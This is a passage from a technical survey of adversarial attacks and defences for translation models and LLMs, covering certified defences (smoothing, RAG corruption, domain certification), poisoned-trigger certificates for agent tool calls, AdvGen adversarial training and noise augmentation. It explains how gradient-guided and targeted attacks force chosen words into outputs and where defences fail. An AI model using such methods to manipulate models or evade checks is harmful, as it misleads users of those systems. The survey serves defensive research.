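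One obstacle is that randomised smoothing, the leading technique, was built for labels. It adds random noise to an input many times and returns the majority label. If the majority label has probability $p_A>0.5$ under Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, no change to the input smaller than $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ can overturn it, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. When whole sentences are the labels, the votes are split among rewordings and none gets a majority. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, call this version "essentially useless". They instead use a second model to sort outputs into classes, either harmful and harmless or groups with the same meaning, and certify the class. This is the right kind of guarantee for attacker-chosen outputs, since harmless rewording no longer counts against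 the model. But it covers only changes to an accompanying image, and they leave character and word edits to future work.

Chen and colleagues certify detectors of harmful prompts against word changes. On average, a detector based on GPT-4o was guaranteed to withstand any change of up to 2.02 tokens. The figure for a Llama-based detector was 6.41 when the attacker could alter only a region at the end of the prompt. These guarantees cover the detector's yes-or-no decision about the prompt, but not what the chatbot writes afterwards.

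Another approach is to limit how much an output can change when the input changes slightly. *Center Smoothing* (2021) does this for models with structured outputs and reports results on autoencoders and image reconstruction. For translation, the difficulty would be choosing a distance measure. If distance were measured by word overlap, the bound would have to be tighter than a single changed word to rule out "arrests" in place of "helps".

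*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents a defence for systems that answer questions from retrieved web passages, and claims it is the first certified defence for free-form text generation. The defence processes groups of passages separately and combines the answers, so that a few malicious passages have limited influence. On one question-answering dataset it answered 71% of questions correctly without an attack, and for 38% Xiang, Wu and colleagues could prove that the answer stays correct whatever the malicious passages contain. The method needs the honest passages to outnumber the malicious ones, which a translation system cannot rely on because it has one source text and the attacker may have written all of it.

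Ghitu and Wicker's certificate directly addresses chosen outputs, but only against poisoned training data. They certified the tool calls of an AI agent against changes to up to 0.5% of the training set. In tests with planted triggers, their voting scheme also cut attack success from 40–48% to below 6%. The guarantee assumes an unaltered prompt, so it does not cover an attacker who searches for a trigger in the finished model. The scheme is also slow because it runs every model in the vote for each word.

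### A bound that covers every input

The closest thing to a guarantee against free search in dialogue comes from Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*. They pair a capable model $L$ with a small guide model $G$ that has trained only on text from the intended domain, such as medical answers. The guide never receives the user's prompt, so the prompt cannot change the probability it gives to a reply. $L$ proposes a reply $y$ of $N$ tokens, and the system returns it only if $\log_2\big(L(y\mid x)/G(y)\big)\le kN$, for a threshold $k$. After $T$ rejected proposals the system declines to answer. For the combined system $M$ this gives

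$$M(y\mid x)\;\le\;2^{kN}\cdot T\cdot G(y)\quad\text{for every input }x.$$

The bound holds however much the attacker edits the prompt, and for gibberish as well as normal questions. For a ten-token reply with $k=5$ and $T=1$, if the guide gives each token a probability of 0.001, no prompt can raise the chance of that reply above about $10^{-15}$. If the guide instead gives each token a probability of 0.05, the bound is above 1 and places no limit on the reply's probability.

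In tests on medical questions, Shakespeare and computer science news, Emde and colleagues set the threshold so that the system rejected 10% of legitimate replies. At that setting, the bound was below $10^{-10}$ for 95% of off-topic samples. Tighter guarantees reduce accuracy. On a medical benchmark, the unprotected model scored 73.4%. The score fell to 66.7% when every tested off-topic reply had a bound of $10^{-5}$, and to 47.7% when the bound was $10^{-10}$.

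Each bound applies to one exact reply. If an attacker would accept any of a million wordings of an insult, the bound on the attacker's success is the sum of a million bounds, and Emde and colleagues say that adding up the bounds for all forbidden replies is intractable. They also expect that the guide will often fail to distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings, so the method can keep a chatbot on its subject but can't make it answer correctly.

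This design suits a help-desk chatbot fairly well, because insults are rare in support conversations and a guide trained on polite conversations should give insults low probability. It works badly for translation, because users may want to translate almost anything. The guide would have to give reasonable probability to every ordinary sentence of the output language, including "attack them".

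## Doubly adversarial inputs, tested on clean text and random word replacement

Without a certificate for translation models, a defence has to be judged by experiments. *Robust Neural Machine Translation with Doubly Adversarial Inputs* (Cheng, Jiang and Macherey, 2019), from Google, trains a Transformer on sentence pairs with alterations to both the source sentence and the earlier output words that the decoder receives as input. (The first author of Seq2Sick is a different Cheng.) Several later teams reimplemented or built on this defence. AdvGen, the procedure that chooses the alterations, uses the model's own gradients, so training includes a white-box attack. Cheng, Jiang and Macherey tested the finished model only on clean text and random word replacement.

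### How AdvGen alters the source sentence

AdvGen takes a source sentence $x$ and its reference translation $y$, and picks a random subset of the positions in $x$ (25% for Chinese-to-English). At each one it looks for a word that fits the sentence but makes the reference translation less likely.

It first computes a gradient. Each word $x_i$ has an embedding $e(x_i)$, the vector that represents it inside the model, and

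$$g_i=\nabla_{e(x_i)}\big[-\log P_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

points in the direction in which a small shift of that vector would raise the loss fastest. The model's Chinese vocabulary has about 46,000 word pieces, and comparing all of them with the gradient at every position would take too long. AdvGen therefore uses a bidirectional language model, which predicts a word from the words on both sides of it. The ten most probable words for the position, minus the original word, form a shortlist $V_i$. AdvGen then picks the word whose direction from the original best matches the gradient:

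$$x'_i=\arg\max_{w\in V_i}\;\cos\big(e(w)-e(x_i),\;g_i\big)$$

*PAEG* (Wan, Yang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of output from its reimplementation of AdvGen. AdvGen replaced the Chinese words for "violence" and "ask" in a sentence whose reference translation includes "family violence, the victim may ask the public security organ for help". The numbers below are invented, and the vectors have two dimensions instead of several hundred. The gradient at "violence" is (0.3, 0.4).

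| Candidate | Step from "violence" | Estimated rise in loss | Cosine with the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| abuse | (1, 1) | 0.7 | 0.99 |
| conflict | (4, 2) | 2.0 | 0.89 |
| dispute | (−2, 1) | −0.2 | −0.18 |

AdvGen picks "abuse", as it did in the published example. The character attack of Ebrahimi and colleagues, which ranks edits by the estimated rise in loss, would have picked "conflict". The cosine doesn't depend on how far away a candidate lies, so AdvGen can pass over the most damaging word. Ignoring distance is defensible because the gradient's estimate becomes less reliable for distant words, but it makes the training attack weaker than it could be. AdvGen also replaces all the chosen words at once, using gradients from the clean sentence. An attacker who recomputed the gradients after each replacement would probably find more damaging inputs, but would need much more computation.

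### How AdvGen alters the decoder's input

In ordinary training, the decoder receives the earlier words of the reference at every step, but when it translates a new sentence, it receives its own earlier words, including any mistakes. Cheng and colleagues reasoned that an altered source causes mistakes that accumulate along the output. They therefore also run AdvGen on the decoder's input $z$, the reference shifted by one place, to get an altered version $z'$.

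The gradient for this second run comes from the loss on the altered source, $-\log P_\theta(y\mid x')$. The shortlist gives equal weight to a language model of the target language and to the translation model's own predictions, so it can include words that the model might wrongly write at that point. AdvGen draws the positions at random but favours output words that the model's attention links to replaced source words. If $M_{ij}$ is the attention weight between source word $i$ and output word $j$, and $\delta_i$ is 1 for a replaced source word and 0 otherwise, the probability of drawing position $j$ is

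$$P(j)=\frac{\sum_i M_{ij}\,\delta_i}{\sum_k\sum_i M_{ik}\,\delta_i}$$

In the example, suppose the two replaced Chinese words have a total attention weight of 0.8 on "violence", 0.7 on "ask", 0.2 on "family" and 0.3 on all the other words. The weights add up to 2.0, so AdvGen draws "violence" with probability 0.40, "ask" with 0.35 and "family" with 0.10. In the published example, the decoder's input became "family abuse, the victim may require". Changing two words on each side is less than the 25% and 50% replacement rates that Wan and colleagues set for this language pair, so the example may be simplified.

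The correct output stays the same, so the decoder still has to produce "the public security organ" when the previous word is "require". This training teaches the decoder to continue correctly after a wrong word, which should limit the damage from a single mistake. It might also help an attacker who wants one wrong word in an otherwise intact translation, as in a push attack, but Cheng and colleagues did not test for this.

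### The training loss

The full objective adds four losses:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{clean}}+\mathcal L_{\text{robust}}+\mathcal L^{x}_{\text{lm}}+\mathcal L^{y}_{\text{lm}}$$

The first term is the usual translation loss on clean pairs. The second is the average of $-\log P_\theta(y\mid x',z')$, the loss on the same reference when both inputs contain replacements. The last two train the language models for the source and target languages. These share their word embeddings with the translation model, so training them also changes that model.

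As in any adversarial training, $y$ must remain correct for $x'$. Cheng and colleagues rely on the language model to keep the replacements close in meaning, but a language model rates how well a word fits its context, and words with opposite meanings often fit equally well. *Generating Authentic Adversarial Examples beyond Meaning-preserving with Doubly Round-trip Translation* (Lai, Yang and colleagues, 2022) shows a case in which a similar model replaced the Chinese word for "support" with the word for "oppose". Its method then changes the reference to match, but AdvGen would keep the original reference and train the model to translate "oppose" as "support". The published example has a milder version of this problem, since a victim who may "require" help has a stronger claim than one who may "ask" for it. Wan and colleagues note that replacing single words can also break up phrases, as when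 "hot dog" becomes "warm dog".

Cheng and colleagues state that AdvGen adds at most 20% to training time. A later reimplementation, in *Masked Adversarial Generation for Neural Machine Translation*, took 3.5 times as long as ordinary training. These figures may not measure the same thing, because the 20% seems to cover only the search for replacements, while the reimplementation also ran the language models and made a second training pass for each batch.

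### Results on clean and noisy text

Cheng and colleagues trained on 1.2 million Chinese-English sentence pairs and tuned their settings on the NIST 2006 evaluation set, where doubly adversarial training raised BLEU from 44.59 to 46.95. BLEU also rose by 1.79 to 2.80 points on five other NIST sets that they had not used for tuning, so the improvement on clean text was not a product of the tuning. For English-to-German, the gain was 1.04 points with a standard Transformer and 1.61 with a larger one.

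They also compared the method with back-translation, which adds training data by machine-translating extra English text into Chinese. Doubly adversarial training scored higher on the tuning set (46.95 against 46.39) and on two of the five test sets, while back-translation scored higher on the other three. Combining the two methods gave 47.74 on the tuning set.

To test robustness, they replaced up to 15% of the words in the tuning set with words that have similar embeddings. They scored the translations with BLEU and self-BLEU.

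| Words replaced | BLEU, Transformer | BLEU, doubly adversarial | Gain | Self-BLEU, Transformer | Self-BLEU, doubly adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 44.59 | 46.95 | 2.36 | 100 | 100 |
| 5% | 41.54 | 44.20 | 2.66 | 77.08 | 82.76 |
| 10% | 38.84 | 41.71 | 2.87 | 62.00 | 69.23 |
| 15% | 35.71 | 39.89 | 4.18 | 52.50 | 60.70 |

The defended model was 4.18 points ahead at 15% noise, but it was already 2.36 points ahead without noise, so only the remaining 1.82 points reflect greater resistance to the replacements. At 5% noise, the corresponding figure was 0.30 points.

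Self-BLEU starts at 100 for both models, so better clean translation doesn't inflate it in the same way. The rise from 52.50 to 60.70 is therefore the best evidence in the paper that the output became more stable. But the defended model's translations still changed considerably, and self-BLEU can stay high when an attacker changes only a single important word.

Adversarial stability training, an earlier method that trains the model to give similar internal representations to clean and noisy input, came close on this measure. At 15% noise its score fell from 45.78 to 38.46, a loss of 7.32 points, compared with 7.06 for doubly adversarial training and 8.88 for the plain Transformer. At 10% noise it lost slightly less than doubly adversarial training, 5.20 points against 5.24. Its self-BLEU was lower at every noise level, however, and was 56.11 at 15%.

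### Which alterations helped

Cheng and colleagues retrained the model with parts of the method removed and scored each version on the clean tuning set.

| Training | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Translation loss only | 44.59 |
| Plus language-model losses | 45.08 |
| Plus language-model losses and altered source | 45.23 |
| Plus language-model losses and altered decoder input | 46.26 |
| Both alterations, without language-model losses | 46.61 |
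| Everything | 46.95 |

Altering only the source added 0.15 points to the version with language-model losses, while altering only the decoder's input added 1.18. In the decoder-only version, AdvGen picked random positions to alter, because there were no replaced source words for the attention weights to follow. Decoder-side changes alone therefore gave most of the improvement on clean text, although an attacker edits the source. This is probably because they prepare the model for its own mistakes, which it also makes on clean text.

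According to the paper's discussion of these results, removing the altered decoder input lowers the score by 1.87 points. The reported scores show a drop of 1.72 (46.95 minus 45.23), and 1.87 is the drop from removing both alterations.

When Cheng and colleagues altered half or three-quarters of the source words and left the decoder's input unchanged, BLEU fell to 44.25 and 44.18, below the ordinary Transformer's score. The best combination altered 25% of the source and 50% of the decoder's input.

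They did not repeat these comparisons on noisy text, so it is unclear which alteration made the model more resistant to replaced words. Altering the source might matter much more on noisy text than it does for clean BLEU.

### How hard the noise test was

The noise was milder than the percentages suggest. For each sentence, Cheng and colleagues generated 100 noisy versions by random replacement and kept the one that a bidirectional language model scored highest. An attacker would instead keep the version that the translation model translated worst. Cheng and colleagues could have run this black-box attack on the same 100 candidates without computing gradients, although it would have required 100 times as many translations.

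The noise also resembled the training data. During training, AdvGen replaced a quarter of the source words with words that a bidirectional language model rated likely. The test replaced up to 15% with similar words and again used a bidirectional language model to select the result. The test sentences came from the set on which Cheng and colleagues had tuned the replacement rates, the shortlist size and the weight of the language model. They did not report noisy results for the other five test sets, so it is uncertain whether the advantage on noisy text carries over to those sets as well as the gain on clean text did.

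Lai and colleagues object to scoring translations against the original reference when a replacement may have changed the meaning, as when "huge" becomes "light". A model that ignores the replaced word can then outscore one that translates it faithfully. Doubly adversarial training also keeps the reference unchanged, which rewards ignoring replaced words, so some of the gain under noise may come from reduced sensitivity to the source.

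Lai and colleagues also used a score that doesn't need the original reference translation. They translated each noisy sentence into the target language and back, then measured BLEU between the result and the noisy sentence. On English-to-German text with similar-word replacements, their defended model scored slightly below the undefended one on ordinary BLEU (17.69 against 17.83) but above it on the round trip (20.73 against 18.50). Round-trip errors can also come from the model that translates back, but the opposite rankings still suggest that small differences under this kind of noise depend on the choice of score.

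Cheng and colleagues compared their method with SwitchOut on clean text but not in the noise test, where random replacement in training would seem most likely to help. SwitchOut replaces random words in both the source and the target without using gradients, and it scored 45.47 on the tuning set. *Masked Adversarial Generation* found that a random-substitution baseline raised consistency from 46.7 to 49.4 when a language model replaced 10% of the words. The paper's learned attack reached 52.1, so random substitution gave half of the gain.

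### Attempts to reproduce the gains

When Wan and colleagues ran doubly adversarial training on Chinese-to-English data from the same source, it raised BLEU on the NIST 2006 set by 1.22 points, about half of the 2.36 originally reported. Averaged over six NIST sets, the gain was 1.51 points, compared with 0.58 for SwitchOut. Their English-to-German scores, 28.40 without the defence and 30.01 with it, match the 2019 scores for the larger Transformer to two decimals, which suggests that they copied these figures instead of rerunning the experiment.

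*Masked Adversarial Generation* reports a failure to reproduce the English-to-German result, even after discussion of the code with the original author. But on a much smaller German-to-English dataset, the reimplementation raised BLEU from 33.5 to 34.9, while random augmentation reached 34.0. The paper argues that adversarial training amounts to using a larger batch, because each step also processes an altered copy of every sentence. Doubling the batch size raised the ordinary model's English-to-German BLEU by 0.6 points with one vocabulary and 0.1 with another. Cheng and colleagues originally claimed a larger gain of 1.04 points for the standard Transformer, but they did not report a comparison with a doubled batch.

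### AdvAug

A year after the first paper, three of the same researchers and a fourth colleague extended the work in *AdvAug* (Cheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2020). They considered AdvGen's sentences unnatural and poorly suited to training a robust model. In their opening example, a Chinese sentence says that a plane missed homes and a hospital. When they replaced the word for "or" with one they describe as a synonym, an ordinary Transformer's output changed from saying the plane "did not touch down at home or hospital" to saying it had landed there. They picked this replacement by hand, but a targeted attack that removes the word "not" is meant to produce the same result.

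AdvAug trains on points between altered sentences. For each training pair it runs AdvGen to get two altered versions, $(x',y')$ and $(x'',y'')$, where $y'$ and $y''$ are altered decoder inputs. It then blends their embeddings position by position:

$$e(\tilde x_i)=\lambda\,e(x'_i)+(1-\lambda)\,e(x''_i)$$

AdvAug treats the decoder inputs the same way. It draws the weight $\lambda$ at random from a Beta distribution, which covers numbers between 0 and 1. At the best setting, the draws clustered around one half, with about nine in ten between 0.3 and 0.7. Suppose one version of the earlier example contains "abuse" and the other still has "violence". With $\lambda=0.6$ and the invented coordinates, the blend is offset from "violence" by (0.6, 0.6), a point that matches no word in the vocabulary. Cheng and colleagues reason that if both versions should have the same translation, so should any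 blend of the two.

AdvAug also changes what the model learns to output on these blends. Instead of the reference words, the model learns to match the probabilities that a frozen copy of the current model gives for the clean sentence pair. Training therefore pushes the model to respond to an altered input as it does to the original, which is close to the stability condition in the previous section, though only for the inputs that AdvGen generates. If the model mistranslates the clean sentence, the training target contains that mistake too. AdvAug starts with all examples and later drops those with the lowest loss to concentrate on hard ones. In the Chinese-to-English experiment, the schedule would have left only the hardest half after 250,000 steps.

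A second loss trains the model on blends of unrelated sentence pairs from the ordinary training data, a technique adapted from mixup in image classification. It also includes the usual translation loss. Training with both losses took about 3.3 times as long as usual.

On clean Chinese-to-English text, AdvAug scored 49.26 on the NIST 2006 set and beat the Transformer by 2.66 to 4.92 points on the five test sets. The gains on the English-to-French and English-to-German test sets were 3.34 and 2.27 points. Blending was essential, since adding two altered versions of each sentence without it did no better than the 2019 method.

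In one partial version, Cheng and colleagues used only the second loss, which blends ordinary sentence pairs and uses no adversarial sentences. This model averaged 44.91 on the five Chinese-to-English test sets, and the 2019 method averaged 44.98. Because blending ordinary pairs improved clean-text scores nearly as much as doubly adversarial training, a gain of that size is not evidence of resistance to attack. Adding the adversarial blends raised the average to 47.07.

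The noise test reused the procedure from 2019 on the same tuning set. The table compares the methods when 15% of the words are replaced. The third row shows a method by Sato and colleagues that adds small gradient-based shifts to the source and target word embeddings instead of replacing words.

| Method | BLEU, clean | BLEU, 15% replaced | Points lost | Share of clean score kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
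| Transformer | 44.59 | 35.71 | 8.88 | 80.1% |
| Adversarial stability training | 45.78 | 38.46 | 7.32 | 84.0% |
| Shifted embeddings | 45.75 | 38.78 | 6.97 | 84.8% |
| Doubly adversarial inputs | 46.95 | 39.89 | 7.06 | 85.0% |
| AdvAug | 49.26 | 41.76 | 7.50 | 84.8% |

AdvAug had the highest score at every noise level. With 5% of words replaced, it lost 1.73 points, compared with 2.75 for doubly adversarial training. By 15%, however, it had lost more than doubly adversarial training, and its lead over that method had shrunk from 2.31 points on clean text to 1.87. All four defences kept about 84% to 85% of their clean score, so at this noise level they differ mostly in how well they translate clean text. Cheng and colleagues did not report self-BLEU for AdvAug, which might have distinguished the methods better.

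### Attacks missing from both papers

Neither paper reports an attack on the finished model. The most obvious choice was AdvGen, which Cheng and colleagues already ran at every training step. They could have applied it to the test sentences using each model's own gradients and compared the damage with that from random replacement at the same rate. The test would have been untargeted, and fairly weak given how AdvGen chooses its words, but it would have measured resistance to the attack used in training. Wan and colleagues instead compared their phrase-level variant with AdvGen on inputs with random replacements, swapped words and synonyms.

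Neither paper tested attacks that force a chosen word into the translation. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, random replacement never put a chosen word into an undefended model's output, so it can't show whether a defence prevents such attacks.

Using gradients would not have been enough by itself either. Wu and colleagues adapted TextFooler, a word-replacement attack, to choose positions using gradients. Before the dictionary check, it inserted the attacker's chosen word in 0.85% of cases, compared with 59.2% for Seq2Sick. This gap depends on how the attacker searches, and it is far larger than any difference between the defences in the noise tests.

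Doubly adversarial training may still make Seq2Sick attacks harder, but Seq2Sick can insert words that make no sense in the sentence, such as "dog Leon comes". Training with AdvGen would rarely include such replacements, because its shortlist contains only the ten words with the highest language-model probability at each position.

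## Noise augmentation and input denoising, tested on typos and other errors

AdvGen computes gradients at every training step to search for adversarial examples. Some defences need less computation because they skip this search. Developers either corrupt training sentences at random or repair the input before or during translation. Between 2017 and 2021, several teams tested such methods on typos, shuffled words and social-media text. None of them ran a targeted attack, so their scores are only indirect evidence of whether these methods stop attackers from controlling the output.

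### Training on typos

Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, tested three models that translate TED talks from French, German or Czech into English. All three read letters or word fragments instead of whole words, which should help with unfamiliar spellings. Belinkov and Bisk added errors to the test sentences without using the models to choose them. Their synthetic errors swapped two adjacent letters in a word, scrambled its letters, or replaced one letter with its neighbour on the keyboard. For natural errors, they collected real misspellings, mostly from Wikipedia edit histories and language learners' writing. They replaced each test word that had a listed misspelling, which changed 40% to 51% of the words.

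One of the models, charCNN, builds a vector for each word by matching short patterns of letters. On French, it scored 42.54 BLEU on clean text and 17.42 on text with natural errors. Belinkov and Bisk then retrained it on copies of the training data corrupted with either one kind of error or a mixture.

| Errors in training (French) | Clean test | Scrambled letters | Keyboard typos | Natural errors |
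|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.54 | 1.71 | 8.26 | 17.42 |
| Scrambled letters | 39.53 | 39.73 | 3.11 | 16.63 |
| Keyboard typos | 38.49 | 1.08 | 38.88 | 16.86 |
| Natural errors | 28.77 | 1.03 | 6.61 | 36.00 |
| Scrambled and keyboard | 39.23 | 39.13 | 38.22 | 18.71 |
| All three | 36.97 | 36.64 | 35.25 | 31.77 |

Each model trained on a single kind of noise handled that kind but did no better than the undefended model on the other two. Training on scrambled letters even made the model worse at handling keyboard typos. A possible explanation is that, after this training, the network's letter filters had nearly equal weights at every position, so they roughly averaged the letters and ignored their order. This helps when the right letters are in the wrong order, but not when a letter is wrong.

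The score of 36.00 for natural errors probably overstates how well the defence works, because the training and test errors came from the same list of misspellings. The German list covered only 1,344 words, with an average of 2.5 misspellings each, so a model could learn most of them as extra vocabulary. An attacker could use misspellings that are not on the list.

In *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019) avoided this overlap by keeping natural errors out of the training data. They trained a Transformer with a character-based encoder on the same TED talks. In training, each word had a 60% chance of staying unchanged and a 10% chance each of losing a letter, gaining one, having one replaced, or having two swapped. The errors changed with every pass through the data.

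When the test text contained as many natural errors as the lists allowed, this training raised the German score from 12.49 to 23.34, the French from 11.48 to 19.43 and the Czech from 16.64 to 18.91. Scores on clean text rose or fell by less than 0.7 points. At a more ordinary error rate, with about 10% of German words misspelled, the training raised the score from 27.93 to 31.32.

Deleted letters mattered most. Without them, the mixture scored only 14.96 on German. This fits Belinkov and Bisk's finding that 32% of the roughly 40 German errors they examined by hand were omissions. None of their synthetic errors removed a letter, which probably explains much of their models' poor performance on natural errors. The models also differed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of deletions.

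The benefit did not extend to Reddit comments, where the noise-trained model scored 24.1 instead of 23.6 for French-to-English and 20.6 instead of 21.1 for English-to-French. Karpukhin and colleagues point out that these comments contain few spelling mistakes. They are hard to translate because of new words, slang, emoticons and abbreviations such as "catho", which is several letters shorter than the standard "catholique".

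An attacker can also go far beyond one random edit per word. The push attack that turned "competition" into "throwaway" rewrote the whole German noun. Even with small edits, Ebrahimi and colleagues' gradient search removed most of what their model had gained from training on noise.

### Making clean and noisy encodings alike

Training on noisy copies affects the encoder only through the final translation. Cheng, Tu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Robust Neural Machine Translation*, added a loss on the encoder's output itself. They were responding to a test in which they replaced one word per sentence with a synonym and found that 69.74% of the translations changed. (Their first author later led the work on doubly adversarial inputs.)

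For a sentence $x$ with reference $y$, they make a perturbed copy $x'$ and minimise

$$\mathcal J=\mathcal L_{\text{true}}(x,y)+\alpha\,\mathcal L_{\text{inv}}(x,x')+\beta\,\mathcal L_{\text{noisy}}(x',y)$$

The first and third terms are the usual translation loss on the clean and the perturbed sentence. The middle term comes from a second network, the discriminator $D$, which receives the encoder's output $H$ and estimates the probability that it came from a clean sentence:

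$$\mathcal L_{\text{inv}}=-\log D(H_x)-\log\big(1-D(H_{x'})\big)$$

Training adjusts the discriminator to lower this loss and, by reversing the sign of the gradient, adjusts the encoder to raise it. If the encoder succeeds, the discriminator outputs 0.5 for every encoding, and each term equals $\ln 2\approx0.69$. The measured loss settled near 0.68, which Cheng and colleagues took as a sign that the discriminator could no longer distinguish the two kinds of encoding. They called the method adversarial stability training, but "adversarial" refers to this contest between networks, and the method involves no attacker.

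The discriminator classifies one encoding at a time, so it requires only that encodings of noisy sentences resemble encodings of clean ones as a group, not that each noisy sentence be encoded like its own clean version. If a perturbed sentence about a policeman helping protesters got the encoding of a clean sentence about a policeman arresting them, the discriminator could not detect the mistake. Only the third term, the translation loss on the perturbed sentence, penalises it, and only for the perturbations drawn in training.

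Cheng and colleagues tried replacing 20% of the words and, separately, adding slight Gaussian noise to every word's embedding. They describe the replacements as words with similar meanings, drawn with probability proportional to $e^{\cos}$, where $\cos$ is the similarity between the two embeddings. But $e^{\cos}$ ranges only from 0.37 to 2.72. In a vocabulary of 30,000 words whose similarities are mostly near zero, a perfect synonym would be drawn about once in 11,000 times. If the code follows the published formula, nearly all the replacements were unrelated words.

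They trained a recurrent network on 1.25 million Chinese-English sentence pairs, then applied five random edits to each sentence in the tuning set.

| Test input | Undefended | Trained with replaced words | Trained with embedding noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41.38 | 43.57 | 44.44 |
| Five swaps of neighbouring words | 32.96 | 36.16 | 35.81 |
| Five words replaced | 21.03 | 30.42 | 24.57 |
| Five words deleted | 28.65 | 31.77 | 30.90 |

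Both versions beat the undefended model on every row, but their clean scores were also higher. With five words replaced, the undefended model lost 20.35 points and the model trained on replaced words lost 13.15. Under swaps and deletions, that model lost only about one point less than the undefended model. The version with embedding noise had the best clean score but lost slightly more than the undefended model under swaps and deletions. As with typos, the defence worked mainly against the kind of error used in training.

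On clean text, the discriminator contributed less than the noisy data did. The two translation losses alone raised the score from 41.38 to 42.93, and adding the discriminator raised it to 43.57. Scores rose by about 1.2 points for English-to-German and by 0.1 to 0.7 for English-to-French.

### Correcting the input

Another option is to correct the input and leave the translation model unchanged. Belinkov and Bisk ran their misspelled test sentences through Google's spell-checker, accepted its first suggestion for every mistake it found, and gave the result to Google Translate. In French, the service scored 43.3 on clean text, 16.7 on misspelled text and 21.4 on corrected text. In German, the scores were 38.7 on clean text, 18.6 on misspelled text and 25.0 on corrected text. In Czech, correction lowered the score from 12.3 to 11.2, probably because the checker often had many possible word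 endings to choose from.

A spell-checker might stop some character attacks, since Ebrahimi and colleagues barred edits that produced another word in the model's vocabulary. None of these studies measured this. Seq2Sick would be largely unaffected because it swaps in whole, correctly spelled words. An attacker who knows which checker is in use could also search for misspellings that it "corrects" into words useful to the attack.

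Zhou, Zeng and colleagues (2019) built error correction into the translation model in *Improving Robustness of Neural Machine Translation with Multi-task Learning*. Their Transformer has one encoder and two decoders. The first decoder rewrites the noisy French sentence as clean French. The second writes the English and can attend to both the original sentence and the cleaned version, so it can still copy an emoji that the first decoder removed. Training requires triples of noisy French, clean French and English. Zhou and colleagues produced the noisy French by back-translation, following *Improving Robustness of Machine Translation with Synthetic Noise* (2019), which imitates the noise of social-media text.

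The tests used two sets of Reddit comments. The second came from a 2019 competition that drew 23 entries from 11 teams, as described in *Findings of the First Shared Task on Machine Translation Robustness* (2019).

| Model | First Reddit set | Competition set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Transformer, clean data | 22.0 | 25.7 |
| Ordinary Transformer, then synthetic noise | 24.6 | 27.1 |
| Two decoders, synthetic noise | 24.5 | 30.3 |
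| Ordinary Transformer, then synthetic noise and real Reddit data | 34.1 | 36.0 |
| Two decoders, then real Reddit data | 31.7 | 32.8 |

The headline result was a 7.1-point gain on the competition set, from 25.7 to 32.8, but an ordinary Transformer trained on the same kinds of noisy text reached 36.0. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this and attribute most of the improvement to the noisy data. The second decoder helped in only one comparison, on the competition set before the models had trained on any real Reddit text.

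Their examples show that a denoiser can introduce errors. In a question about playing a game on "pc", the first decoder changed "pc" to "peloton", and the translation became "play on pellets". In a sentence calling the French champions of the double negative, it produced "voie" (way) for the second half of the phrase, and the English became "double-track". This kind of denoiser also gives an attacker another sequence-to-sequence model to fool. If the attacker can force a chosen word into the cleaned sentence, the second decoder may treat it as part of the source, although in these examples it mostly made little use of the first decoder's output. Zhou and colleagues suggest restricting the denoiser to minimal edits that keep the meaning. *Revisiting Robust Neural Machine Translation* (2020) partly does this with an extra decoder layer that generates clean forms of only the noisy words.

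### Reconstructing a word from its context

Correcting the text requires some idea of the clean version. *Addressing the Vulnerability of NMT in Input Perturbations* (Xu, Aw and colleagues, 2021) instead repairs the model's internal vectors. In a Transformer, each word's vector mixes in information from the other words, so one strange word disturbs the representation of the whole sentence. In one example, an ordinary model translated a Chinese comment about scoring quickly in a game as "take points thief fast", because the word for "thief" is also slang for "very".

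During training, they replace about 10% of the source words with made-up words drawn from a list of 10,000. These have no spelling, only vectors that start out random and change as training proceeds. A small extra layer, $\text{NAL}$, then learns to turn the disturbed vectors back into the undisturbed ones. If $c_l$ is the output of the attention step in encoder layer $l$ for the clean sentence and $c'_l$ the output for the disturbed one, the extra loss is

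$$\sum_{l}\big\lVert c_l-\text{NAL}(c'_l)\big\rVert^2$$

When the finished model translates, every layer passes its vectors through $\text{NAL}$. The decoder is handled similarly, but its replacement is an average of the three words closest in meaning.

On Chinese-to-English, the method raised the average score on five news sets from 45.00 to 46.01 and the score on 2,000 social-media sentences from 22.41 to 24.04. French-to-English scores rose by 1.0 and 1.4 points on two news sets and by 1.3 and 1.1 on two sets of Reddit comments. Because the French gains were about as large on edited news as on informal text, they look more like a general improvement in translation than resistance to noise.

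Xu and colleagues also compare their method with adversarial stability training, which appears to score below an undefended Transformer (42.50 against 45.00). The comparison means little because the adversarial stability training figures for five of the six news sets match those that Cheng and colleagues published for a recurrent network. Xu and colleagues' undefended Transformer scored 46.77 on the NIST 2006 set, almost the same as the 46.95 published for doubly adversarial inputs two years earlier.

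The amount of training data mattered much more than the defence. A system trained on 25 million sentence pairs, twenty times as many, scored 39.01 on the Chinese social-media set before any work on robustness. Further training on 125,000 social-media pairs raised the score to 40.56, and reconstruction added another 0.26.

Reconstruction might weaken some targeted attacks, since it reduces the influence of words that don't fit their neighbours, and Seq2Sick's inserted words often don't fit. But Seq2Sick uses the gradients of the model under attack, and $\text{NAL}$ is differentiable, so an adaptive attacker could optimise through it. Reconstruction could also reduce the influence of a word that is surprising but correct.

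### Dialogue edits that should and should not change the reply

All the methods so far teach a model to keep its output steady. In *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*, Niu and Bansal (2018) also tested the opposite failure, in which a model gives the same reply after the meaning of the message has changed. They used the Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus, a million technical-support chats. They scored their main model, a recurrent encoder-decoder called VHRED, by how well the technical verbs in its replies matched those in the human replies. Its F1 score was 5.94 out of 100, so few of the verbs matched.

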